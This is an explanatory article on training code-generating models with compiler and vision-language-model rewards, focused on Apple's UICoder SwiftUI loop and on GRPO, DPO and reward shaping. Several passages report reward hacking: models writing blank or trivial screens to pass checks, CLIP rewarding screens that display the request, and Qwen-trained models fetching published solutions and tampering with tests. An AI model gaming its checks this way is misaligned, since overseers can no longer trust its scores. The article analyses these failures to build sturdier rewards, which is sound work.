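# Training code-generating models with feedback from compilers and vision-language models instead of human ratings

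## What human ratings do in training, and what could replace them

Code-generating models are language models that turn a request in plain words into a program. People often want these programs to produce things to look at and use, such as web pages, phone screens, charts, slides and vector drawings. To improve a model's code for these tasks, developers have mostly relied on people to write example programs or rate the model's attempts. Software can do the rating instead. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, checks whether the code is valid. A renderer, such as a web browser, turns the code into a picture. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, then scores how well the picture fits the request.

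Suppose a model is asked for a login screen with three stacked buttons, for signing in by email, with Google or with Apple. A person rating its answer would check whether the code runs, whether the screen looks like the request (three buttons, one above another, with readable labels), and whether the buttons do anything when pressed. An answer can pass one of these checks and fail another. A missing bracket prevents the screen from appearing, while valid code can still put the buttons side by side. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebGen-R1* that a page can look flawless but have broken event handlers, the pieces of code that respond to a click. Some automated systems now divide the evaluation the same way. *WebUIProof* (2026), a benchmark for generated web interfaces, includes a training method whose reward depends on whether the project builds and runs, how its screenshots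 look and how many interaction tests it passes.

### Where people come into training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages and code repositories. This teaches it what code tends to look like, whether good or bad. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on requests paired with good answers, which makes it more likely to produce those answers. Then, in preference training, people compare several of the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they favoured.

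Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors as labellers and collected example answers for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of model answers for about 33,000. They used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and score, to tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

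To get a number out of mere comparisons, developers usually assume a simple rule, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

so a lead of one point means that people pick A about 73% of the time. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

This method suits code poorly because labellers often can't tell a good program from a bad one by reading it. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) timed 18 software developers as they chose between pairs of programs. Each choice took a developer 7.8 minutes on average. With three developers per pair, a comparison took 23.4 minutes of work and cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage, which few experienced programmers would accept. Comparing one pair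 for each of OpenAI's 33,000 prompts, again with three developers per pair, would take nearly 12,900 hours. The developers' majority vote scored 84.9% at picking the correct program but only 59.7% at picking the more secure one, largely because they rated most of the security pairs as ties.

People can compare pictures much faster than programs, but they often disagree about which is better. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) reports feedback on generated screens from 21 professional designers at Apple. The designers ranked 4.8 pairs a minute, but took 3.45 minutes to correct a screen in design software. Six researchers then judged a sample of the resulting pairs without knowing which screen the designer had preferred. They agreed with the designer on 49.2% of ranked pairs, about the rate expected by chance, and on 76.1%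 of pairs that set a designer's correction against the original. Rankings were quick enough to collect in bulk but were also the noisiest feedback, though the comparison is a little unfair to ranking because the team had already removed the obviously bad screens and left the designers with close calls.

### Why unit tests don't fill the gap

For ordinary code, unit tests are a well-established substitute for human raters. A unit test runs code on a known input and compares the result with a known answer. For example, a sorting program given the list 3, 1, 2 must return 1, 2, 3. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and recommend using compiler and test results as the main reward for code generation wherever they are available.

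It's hard to say what the known answer would be for a login screen. Matching the code against a reference program won't work because, as *WebRenderBench* (Lai, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) notes, a single design has many valid implementations. A unit test could count three buttons but miss that they overlap, because unit tests for this kind of code are "pixel-blind", as *ReLook* (2025) puts it. Whole web applications are even harder to check. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) observes that their correctness depends on deployment, on how a browser draws the page and on what happens in realistic use, none of which terminal or compiler output captures.

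*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, compares the tradeoffs of different kinds of checks. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wanted. Expert review covers far more and is also hard to fool, but it is too expensive to use at the scale of training. Language-model judges are affordable and have broad coverage, but a model in training can learn to exploit them.

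### Policy, rollout, reward and reward hacking

The *policy* is the code-writing model being trained. A *rollout* is one complete output that the policy samples for a prompt during training, here a whole program for the login screen. The *reward* is the number that the rollout receives, and training changes the policy in whatever way raises that number.

If the reward is 1 whenever the code compiles, code that produces an empty screen earns as much as code for a beautiful login page and is easier to write, so a policy trained on this reward may well drift towards empty screens. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving what its designers meant it to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance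 on the true reward. The paper also examines when a proxy is safe, meaning that increasing it can never reduce the true reward. If the policy can be any mixture of behaviours, this is almost never the case, because it requires one of the two reward functions to be constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward.

This mathematical possibility also occurs in practice, even with unit tests. The Qwen Team trained models to fix real bugs from public code repositories and found them fetching published solutions and tampering with the tests. *The Verification Horizon* reports that after the team added a check on task quality and a monitor for such behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks the model solved by shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved without shortcuts rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

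### How a score changes a model

**Filtering**, also known as rejection sampling, is the simplest method. The model writes many programs, automated checks discard the failures, and the model is then trained on the rest with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using them in place of human demonstrations. Rejected programs have no effect on training, so the model isn't directly taught what to avoid, and a program that barely passed counts as much as an excellent one.

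Which version of the model writes the programs also matters. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, compared filtering outputs from a fixed starting model with filtering fresh outputs from the model as it improved. The two did about equally well early in training, but the fresh outputs were clearly better later, as one would expect once the model's outputs no longer closely resemble those of the starting model.

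**Direct preference optimization**, or DPO, does use the failures. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train on such pairs without a separate reward model, because the policy can serve as its own. The implied score of an answer y to a prompt x is

β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

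where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and β controls how closely training ties the policy to that copy. Put these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula above and the result is something to optimize directly. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the implied scores have the pair the wrong way round.

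Training on preferences doesn't mathematically require a person to choose between answers. If a compiler accepts one program and rejects another, the two programs form a preference pair. But a pair records only which answer was better, not by how much.

**Group relative policy optimization**, or GRPO, uses the numbers themselves. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it, and it has since spread widely. For each prompt the policy samples a group of rollouts, every rollout gets a reward, and the method works out how each one did compared with its siblings:

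A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, r_i is the reward of rollout i, mean is the group's average reward, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread. The result, A_i, is the *advantage* of rollout i. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

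Suppose the policy writes four login screens. One doesn't compile and gets 0, two have the buttons in the wrong arrangement and get 0.5, and one is right and gets 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the correct screen more likely and the broken one less likely, and the other two have no influence. Every token (a word or fragment of code) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training discourages the good lines in a broken program along with the bad one. To keep training stable, the method caps how much credit a single update can get for changing a token's probability and penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

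The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward by training another network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, as the amount of data grows, GRPO becomes equivalent to a method that is given such an estimate at every step. However, GRPO needs many rollouts. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 for each of around 144,000 questions, so one pass through the questions would require scoring more than nine million outputs. A panel of designers won't score that many, so the reward has to come from software, even if that software learned from human ratings.

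If all rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens when the task is so hard that every program fails, or when the scorer gives every program full marks. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences, so rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72. The first pattern, coming from a compiler, is a real success among failures, while the second, coming from a visual score, may be noise, but GRPO gives both the same weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias towards prompts with little variation, along with a proposal to drop the division. However, dropping it gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few rollouts succeed, and the model may learn the most from those.

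### Two kinds of vision-language model

The term "vision-language model" covers two rather different instruments, and both turn up as sources of reward.

An embedding model turns its inputs into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The best known is CLIP, which has one encoder for text and another for images. Its training pulls the vectors of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. A screenshot's score against a request is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. This single number doesn't show what is wrong with the screenshot. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this kind of score to train a simulated humanoid robot without the expense of human feedback. They specified each pose only with a sentence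 such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned five of the eight poses they tried. The failures included standing on one leg and crossing its arms.

A generative model reads an image and written instructions, then writes a reply, which can be a list of faults, a yes or no, or a score. Jiang and colleagues give such a model the request and screenshots of the finished site, and it returns a score from 0 to 5 that covers layout, colours, typography and fit with the request. A developer can ask this kind of model directly whether the three buttons are stacked, and can change the criterion by editing a sentence. It generally needs more computation because it has to write out its answer. Both kinds are what Masud and colleagues call learned evaluators. Unlike a compiler's result, their scores depend on the particular model and may shift when someone replaces it.

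### How the pieces came together

The idea of replacing human raters with a model came from work on chatbots. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model rate outputs against a written list of principles, a method that became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In the same year, CodeRL used compiler and test results to train code models.

Visual feedback for interface code followed in 2023. In *Learning UI-to-Code Reverse Generator Using Visual Critic Without Rendering*, Soselia, Saifullah and Zhou (2023) trained a model to reproduce a screenshot as web code, with a reward based on how much the shapes in its page overlapped those in the screenshot. Because rendering every attempt in a browser was slow, they trained a second language model to predict from the code alone which of four bands the overlap would fall into. Only the top band earned a positive reward.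 Average overlap rose from 0.64 for their baseline to 0.79, although most of the experiments used toy pages with at most six randomly placed shapes and buttons. In *UICoder*, Wu, Schoop and colleagues (2024) worked on app screens and replaced human annotators with a compiler and CLIP.

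## A complete loop: filtering a model's own code with a compiler and an image-text score

UICoder, which Wu and colleagues built at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, writes app screens in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building user interfaces. The team trained it on programs that it and its predecessors had written, and used a compiler and a CLIP model to choose which programs to keep. The experiments are from 2023 and the scores are outdated, but the loop is simple enough to follow from end to end.

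### The starting model and its requests

The team started from StarChat-Beta, a 15-billion-parameter model that was then the best code model available without usage restrictions. It had seen hardly any Swift, the language used to write SwiftUI programs. StarChat-Beta is a version of StarCoder tuned to follow instructions, and *StarCoder* (2023) reports that its training data covered 86 programming languages but left out Swift "due to human error". Of the ten thousand examples used in the later instruction tuning, only one contained Swift. The model probably learned what Swift it knew from stray web pages. It needed to know some because a filter can only choose among programs the model can already write.

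The team based the requests on three existing collections with about 800,000 screenshots of iPhone and Android apps. None included source code, so the model never saw a correct answer. Only one collection came with descriptions written by people. For that collection, *Screen2Words*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) had 85 professional labellers write 112,085 summaries of 22,417 Android screens. They were instructed to describe what a screen was for in 5 to 10 words, rather than just its colours and shapes. Such summaries suit a voice assistant, one of the intended uses, but give little detail for designing a screen.

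UICoder's early outputs were correspondingly plain, so the team had another language model write 200,000 alternative descriptions, many with more detail. This model couldn't see the screens and might invent things, so the team used CLIP to compare each new description with the original screenshot and dropped the poor matches. An image-captioning model, BLIP-2, described the screenshots in the other two collections.

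### From a request to a training example

For each program, the system picked a description at random and put it into a fixed prompt asking for a complete SwiftUI view with realistic placeholder data. Because the selection was random, some descriptions got several programs and others got none. Each round of generation took about a week and yielded 100,000 to 200,000 programs.

Scripts first tried to repair common mistakes, using line numbers from the compiler's error messages and hand-written text patterns to find and replace the faulty code. This took much less compute than asking a language model to fix each program. Wu and colleagues don't report how many programs the scripts rescued, or whether the scripts also ran when the team tested the finished model, so it's hard to say how much of the final compile rate is due to the model alone.

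**Compilation and rendering.** The Swift compiler then accepted or rejected each program, and the team ignored warnings. Accepted programs ran in a simulated iPhone, which produced a screenshot. If the code called for photos or icons, a text-to-image model generated them, because the team found that this worked better for CLIP scoring than grey rectangles. Nobody has read the code before it runs, so Wu and colleagues recommend running it in an isolated virtual machine.

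**Scoring.** OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP, compared the screenshot with the description. The team put some hopeful phrases in front of each description, including "well-designed" and "design awards winner", presumably to favour screenshots that resemble good design as well as the right subject. They also noticed that CLIP sometimes gave a high score to a screen that simply displayed the text of the request. To counter this, they averaged in a comparison with the real app screenshot behind the description:

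score = ½ · [ cos(screenshot, description) + cos(screenshot, original screen) ]

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two CLIP vectors. The added term makes it harder to score well by copying out the request, but it probably also costs a good design some points if it looks unlike the original app.

A program needed a similarity of at least 0.35 to the text and 0.75 to the original screen, and it also had to pass a percentile threshold. The percentile threshold keeps a fixed share of the best-scoring programs, so the standard rises as the model improves. The fixed minimums exclude low-scoring programs that rank high only because the rest of the batch is worse. The team adjusted these settings between rounds to make the filter stricter and to keep the training set small enough for their hardware.

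9to5Mac's *Apple trained an LLM to teach itself good UI code in SwiftUI* and TechRadar's *Apple employees built an LLM that taught itself* both report that GPT-4V, a generative vision-language model from OpenAI, compared the screens with the descriptions. The paper describes using only OpenCLIP for this. The difference matters because OpenCLIP, unlike GPT-4V, can't follow an instruction such as "check that the labels are readable".

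The last filter removed near-duplicates. It grouped programs whose screenshots had CLIP vectors close together and kept only the highest-scoring program in each group. Without this filter, slight variations on one reliable login screen could have filled the training set.

In the first round, only 0.4% of the programs survived, which is 400 to 800 for a batch of 100,000 to 200,000. Most of the early rejects didn't compile, while in later rounds more were rejected for low relevance or duplication. The team then fine-tuned the model on the survivors with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The fine-tuned model wrote the next batch, and the process repeated. Over five rounds the models wrote nearly a million programs. That total includes the code that failed, although TechRadar calls the programs "working".

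### What repeated filtering does to a model

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a very similar loop at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems and programming exercises, and set out the theory. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the current model answers request x with program y, and let r(x,y) be 1 if the program passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The surviving programs then follow the distribution

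q(y|x) ∝ r(x,y) · p(y|x)

which is the model's own distribution with the failures removed and the rest scaled up to fill the gap. Fine-tuning looks for new weights θ that make the following as large as possible, averaged over the sampled programs:

r(x,y) · log p_θ(y|x)

A failed program contributes zero, so it drops out.

Filtering therefore moves probability towards whatever passes most often, which may not be what is best. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of plain and elaborate screens, and 10% of the plain ones compile but only 1% of the elaborate ones. The survivors will include ten plain screens for every elaborate one, and the next model will learn from that mixture. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect, observing that a yes-or-no compile result can encourage a model to avoid errors by writing very simple programs instead of learning to write harder ones correctly. Removing duplicates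 and requiring a match with the description both help counter this, but UICoder's programs remained relatively simple.

More rounds of training don't always help. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, mathematics scores kept rising over several rounds, but on the programming exercises most of the gain came in the first round and further rounds made the model worse. The team suspected overfitting, because performance on the training problems kept improving throughout and there were only 2,342 programming exercises to learn from, compared with 7,500 mathematics problems. UICoder had far more requests to draw on, so overfitting should be less of a risk.

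Each round can fine-tune either the original model or the latest one. Singh and colleagues restarted from the original every time and compared this with continuing from the latest. The two methods did about equally well on the exercises the models had trained for, but restarting gave clearly better results on a separate programming benchmark. Wu and colleagues seem to have restarted with UICoder too, since the abstract of their conference version describes each new model as the original fine-tuned on the refined data.

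### Results after five rounds

The team tested UICoder on 200 new descriptions, each written by one of the researchers from a real screenshot. The descriptions averaged 23.6 words, several times longer than the summaries in *Screen2Words*, and the original screens had about 20 elements each. StarChat-Beta's code compiled for 3% of the descriptions, and the rate rose to 79% after four rounds of filtering and fine-tuning. The biggest improvement came in the first round, and the average CLIP score peaked in the third.

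The team also changed the training data along the way, so the curve doesn't show the effect of repetition alone. The first round used only the descriptions written by people. The team added the longer rewritten descriptions and the iPhone screenshots later, after looking at the model's output.

For the main comparison, Wu and colleagues also had people choose between screenshots from different models and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A model with rating R_A should beat one with rating R_B with probability

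1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

which is the Bradley–Terry model in different units. The GPT models are the versions that OpenAI offered in August and September 2023. The three versions of UICoder differ in their last stage of training.

| Model | Elo rating | Compile rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1224 | 0.88 | 0.416 |
| GPT-4 | 1189 | 0.81 | 0.419 |
| UICoder-Filtered | 1099 | 0.79 | 0.404 |
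| UICoder-DPO | 1091 | 0.75 | 0.393 |
| UICoder-Top | 1084 | 0.82 | 0.396 |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 873 | 0.27 | 0.368 |
| WizardCoder | 870 | 0.23 | 0.393 |
| StarChat-Beta | 773 | 0.03 | 0.334 |

By the Elo formula, UICoder-Filtered should win 87% of its comparisons with StarChat-Beta, 37% of those with GPT-4 and 33% of those with GPT-3.5. The team guessed that GPT-3.5 rated higher than GPT-4 because GPT-4 attempted longer and more complex programs and so made slightly more errors, which is another case of a compile check favouring shorter, simpler code. Among the UICoder models, only UICoder-Top passed GPT-4 on compile rate, by two programs in 200, though 9to5Mac reported that UICoder in general had done so.

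### How much of the Elo gain comes from compiling

The ratings come from about 3,000 comparisons by six raters, all members of the research team with doctorates in human-computer interaction. They didn't know which model had produced which screenshot. They were asked to pick the screen that better matched the description, with attention to structure and layout, or to call the two about the same. They saw only still images and didn't interact with the interfaces.

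Raters often didn't have two screens to compare. If only one of the two programs compiled, it won automatically, and if neither compiled, the comparison counted as a tie. The published compile rates give a rough estimate of how much this rule affects the results. StarChat-Beta fails on 97% of descriptions and UICoder-Filtered on 21%. If the failures are independent, UICoder wins automatically in about 77% of comparisons, the two tie in about 20%, and both produce a screen in only about 2%. If each tie counts as half a win and raters chose at random whenever there were two screens, UICoder would still score 88%, almost the same as the 87% that the Elo ratings imply.

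So the rise in rating from 773 to 1099 is strong evidence that UICoder learned to write SwiftUI that compiles, but almost none that its screens look better than the base model's. The same is true of its lead over WizardCoder. If compile rates decided what they could and coin tosses settled the rest, UICoder would score 78%, and the ratings imply 79%.

The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative about design because the two models' programs compile at nearly the same rate. A back-calculation from the ratings suggests that raters favoured GPT-4's screen about 68% of the time when both programs compiled. By 2023 standards, UICoder had nearly caught up in writing valid code, but the screens its code produced were still well behind.

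The table's other two columns, compile rate and CLIP score, also need some care because the same measures were used to select the training data. This matters little for compile rate, which directly measures whether programs compile and was tested on new descriptions. CLIP score is a weaker proxy, and a model trained on high-scoring screens may learn to produce features that CLIP scores highly as well as features that people like. The team used a larger and more accurate CLIP model for testing than for filtering the training data, which helps a bit, but the two models are similar and probably make some of the same errors.

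StarChat-Beta's CLIP score is even less reliable. Only 3% of its outputs compiled, which gave about six working screens. Its average of 0.334 probably covers only those six, since counting the failures as zeros would have put it below 0.03.

Wu and colleagues also don't report a training run that used the compiler without CLIP, so we can't tell from their results how much the image-text score contributed. The compiler alone might account for most of the improvement.

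### Ranking programs instead of filtering them

After the fourth round, the team also tried to use the failures that filtering had discarded. They had the model write ten programs for each description, using several hand-made sampling settings to get more variety, and ranked them with simple rules. Programs that compiled came first, from highest to lowest CLIP score, followed by those that didn't, from largest to smallest share of error-free lines.

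They then trained three models from the same starting point. UICoder-DPO learned from pairs of better and worse programs by direct preference optimization. UICoder-Top learned by ordinary fine-tuning on only the best of each ten programs, so every description used had an example. UICoder-Filtered, the control, went through one more round of training with the old filter.

Preference training brought no clear gain. The three Elo ratings are within 15 points of each other, so the best model should beat the worst about 52% of the time. This number of comparisons can't detect such a small difference. UICoder-DPO had the lowest compile rate, 0.75 against 0.79 for the control, and Wu and colleagues link this to ranking failed programs by their error-free lines.

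The rule looks flawed. When both programs in a pair fail, the preferred one is still broken, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. The measure also favours longer programs. With one bad line, a fifty-line program scores 0.98 and a ten-line program scores 0.90, though each may need only one correction. The team would have preferred to count the changes needed to fix a program, but compiler output doesn't directly provide that number.

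Still, a drop from 0.79 to 0.75 is only eight programs out of 200, which could easily be chance. DPO also needs much more memory than ordinary fine-tuning, so the team stored that model's weights at a lower precision, which may have hurt its performance. They also suggest that their training settings weren't ideal. The experiment is a reason to distrust this particular ranking of failures, but it is weak evidence about preference training in general.

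### Training other models on the same data

Generation alone took a week per round of the loop, so Wu and colleagues tested whether other models could skip the loop and train on the programs that survived its last round. They fine-tuned three models on this data, all with the same settings.

After training on this data, MPT-30B-Instruct, about twice UICoder's size, raised its compile rate from 0.14 to 0.78. MPT-7B-Instruct, about half UICoder's size, rose from 0.13 to 0.69. Octocoder, a newer relative of StarChat-Beta, rose only from 0.06 to 0.51, perhaps because its earlier training on commit messages had prepared it for a different kind of request. The three models' Elo ratings were 1047, 1015 and 959 respectively, all below UICoder's but well above those of the downloadable models that hadn't trained on this data.

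Much of what the loop produced is therefore in the dataset and can be passed on to other models with little effort. The team takes the remaining gap as a sign that several rounds are worthwhile. That may be right, but the models also differed in size and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't establish this. None of the models trained on the dataset did better than the model that wrote it.

### Faults that got through both checks

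A SwiftUI program can compile and score well with CLIP and still produce a poor screen. Wu and colleagues found text overflowing its box, poor contrast, badly formatted data and controls users couldn't reach. CLIP scores were useful for identifying broadly relevant screens and separating very good ones from very bad ones, but poor for comparing finer design choices. The team suspects that few of CLIP's training images were interface screenshots.

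CLIP is also known to be bad at counting. The team gives a login page with three buttons stacked vertically as an example of a request it might misjudge. Because CLIP scored a single screenshot of each app's opening state, a button that did nothing when pressed didn't lower the program's score. In their later paper on designer feedback, Wu and colleagues concluded that UICoder's training had improved syntax more than design.

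More recent systems use the same loop with a different filter. The slide-making environment in *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large language model, renders the slides and checks their layout. In *WebWorld* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model proposes improvements to a web page, and the system then operates the edited page in a real browser. An edit enters the training set only if it achieves its stated aim and everything that worked before still works. *WebWorld* also includes the kind of controlled comparison that UICoder lacks.

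The WebWorld team trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of data chosen by different rules, then scored them on a benchmark of interactive pages. The baseline, trained on unfiltered pages, scored 44.5. Training on pages that passed the full browser check raised the score by 4.8 points. When the team loosened the acceptance rule and no longer required pages to pass the browser check, the gain shrank to 0.4 points, and the model passed fewer functional tests than the baseline.

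A filter based on the vision-language model's judgments gained 3.5 points, more than that, but trailed the full check by several points on the functional tests. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may not hold up. The larger differences suggest that how much a model gains from its own code depends heavily on the filter, and that judging pages by sight, without using them, can recover a good part of the overall score while missing many pages that don't work.

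### What people still did

With UICoder's automated checks, people didn't have to write example programs or rate the model's attempts during training. But the first round of training still depended entirely on descriptions that people had written for *Screen2Words*. The labellers spent around 50 hours each on these summaries and related annotations, or more than 4,000 hours in all. Anyone could reuse this existing work, but a team starting on a kind of interface without such a collection would have to pay for one or generate the descriptions. Wu and colleagues expected to need synthetic descriptions to apply the method to web pages.

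Researchers also set the filter's thresholds, mostly by trial and error, chose the sampling settings, and wrote the repair rules. Their most important contribution may have been looking at the results between rounds, because the loop could not detect that its descriptions had too little detail or that CLIP was scoring screens higher for displaying the request. A person had to notice each problem and decide what to change.

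## What a compiler can tell a model in training

Most of UICoder's measured progress came from a binary signal of whether the Swift compiler accepted each program. Compilers also report details such as the location and type of each error, and several teams have tried to use these to build a better reward. But a compiler never receives the user's request, so its output can't show whether the program does what the user asked for.

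### What compiling checks

A compiler works through source code in stages. It first checks syntax, such as whether every bracket and quotation mark closes. Next it looks up names to make sure every function and variable in the code exists. In a typed language such as Swift, it also checks types, which stops a program from passing a number to a function that expects text. When it finds problems, it prints diagnostics, which are messages that describe each problem and give its location.

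This is the core of a login screen in SwiftUI:

```swift
VStack {
    Button("Email") { }
    Button("Google") { }
    Button("Apple") { }
}
```

`VStack` arranges its contents from top to bottom. If the model writes `Vstack`, with a lowercase s, the compiler rejects the program because nothing has that name. If it writes `HStack`, which is also one character off, the compiler accepts the program, but the buttons appear side by side. The compiler also accepts the empty braces after each label, which mean the buttons do nothing when pressed.

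A program that compiles can still crash, for example by reading the fourth item in a list of three. How much is checked also depends on the language. Python rejects bad syntax before a program starts, but a misspelled name causes an error only when the program reaches that line. Browsers repair malformed HTML and display what they can, so a web page with many mistakes can still load. Compiling is therefore stronger evidence of correct code for a Swift app than loading is for a web page.

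### Four rewards for the same three programs

Suppose a policy writes three programs for the login screen. The first is a complete twenty-line screen, correct except for the misspelled `Vstack`. The second compiles but crashes when opened. The third compiles, runs and shows a blank screen. A single unit test checks that the screen has three buttons.

| Reward | Near miss | Crash | Blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
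| Pass or fail | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tiers | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Diagnostic count (−0.5 per error) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Line-level credit | −1 on one line, 0 on the rest | 0 on every line | 0 on every line |

The tier values come from *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which gives a reward of −1.0 to a program that doesn't compile, −0.6 to one that crashes, −0.3 to one that runs but fails any test, and +1.0 to one that passes every test.

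All four schemes rank the near miss last, and none ranks anything above the blank screen. A programmer would much rather have the near miss, which takes one keystroke to fix. Interface code often has no unit test, and the tiers then work even less well, because the blank screen passes every test there is and earns +1.0.

Under GRPO, counting diagnostics can penalize the near miss as heavily as pass or fail does. After GRPO rescales the rewards, both schemes give these three programs the same advantages of −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71. The count matters only when the group contains failing programs with different numbers of errors. With a fourth program that has six errors, the near miss gets an advantage of +0.30 under the diagnostic count, compared with −1 under pass or fail.

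The number of diagnostics a compiler reports is a poor guide to how much work a repair would take, because one missing bracket can cause a string of errors further down. A raw count also favours shorter programs, which have fewer places to go wrong, whereas UICoder's ranking by error-free lines favoured longer ones.

### Which part of the program to blame

Le and colleagues thought a single reward for a whole program was too coarse, because one extra space can break the code. They trained a model on Python programming problems with unit tests and changed the plain tiered reward in two ways.

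First, they subtracted a baseline: the reward of the program that the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. If that program crashes (−0.6), one that runs but fails a test (−0.3) gets +0.3, and training encourages it even though it is wrong. Second, they trained a smaller network, the critic, to predict from the problem and the program which of the four outcomes would occur. Each token then gets the weight

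(r(program) − r(baseline)) · q_t

where q_t is the probability that the critic, at token t, assigns to the outcome that actually occurred. Take the near miss, with a baseline program that crashes. The difference in reward is −0.4. If the critic puts the probability of a compile error at 0.9 on `Vstack` and at 0.2 on some harmless token, the two get −0.36 and −0.08, so training discourages the typo much more than the rest.

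In the team's comparisons, the baseline and critic worked best together, and removing the baseline hurt performance most. Without it, nearly every program the model wrote early on got a negative reward, even those better than its usual attempt. The critic only predicts which tokens are at fault, though, so it may pick out the wrong one.

Compile errors don't strictly require a critic, since the diagnostics already give locations. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) uses those locations directly. Its system checks each token against Python's grammar as the model writes it. It then runs a linter, a program that flags suspicious code without executing it, and traces each warning back to the tokens responsible. For robot-control programs, it also traces simulator errors back to the tokens responsible.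 A failed unit test doesn't point to a line, so the system spreads that penalty evenly over the code.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters this way. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and from 41.3% to 55.6% on a version with stricter tests. The robot results are more revealing, because they show where each program failed:

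| Outcome on 80 robot tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 |
| Error in the simulator | 3 | 28 |
| Ran but didn't do the task | 0 | 27 |
| Did the task | 0 | 14 |

After training, the model made 66 fewer Python errors and solved 14 more tasks. Most of the repaired programs failed later, either because they attempted something physically impossible or because they ran without errors but did the wrong thing.

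Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with the same checks but a single reward for the whole program, so their results can't show how much the token-level credit helped. They list that experiment as future work, along with correcting the reward's bias related to program length.

### Paying for each error removed

A coding agent edits a project over many steps, so it can be rewarded after each edit. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes basing this reward on how the diagnostics change. A language server is the program that finds the errors a code editor underlines. It reports problems, types and definitions without needing a full build.

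The proposal gives every state of the project a score, called its potential:

Φ = −w_D·D + w_S·S + w_A·A

Here D is the number of diagnostics. S runs from 0 to 1 and records how far the tool has confirmed that a planned edit is safe to apply. A, also from 0 to 1, is the tool's confidence that it has found the piece of code the agent referred to. The w's are weights. The reward for a step is

r = γ·Φ(after) − Φ(before) − w_E·E

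where E is 1 if the tool returned an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. In Zhang's main example, γ is 1 and an agent renames a function. The diagnostics fall from 5 to 2, safety rises from 0 to 1 and confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

The reason for using differences in potential is to prevent a simple exploit. If an agent earned a bonus for every error it removed and paid nothing for adding one, it could add errors and remove them again forever. With differences, adding three errors costs exactly what removing them earns. When γ is 1 and there are no tool errors, the rewards over a whole episode add up to

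(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

and everything in between cancels. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. If every episode from a given start collects the same total in shaping rewards, those rewards can't make one policy better than another. They only give the agent earlier hints about the task's own reward.

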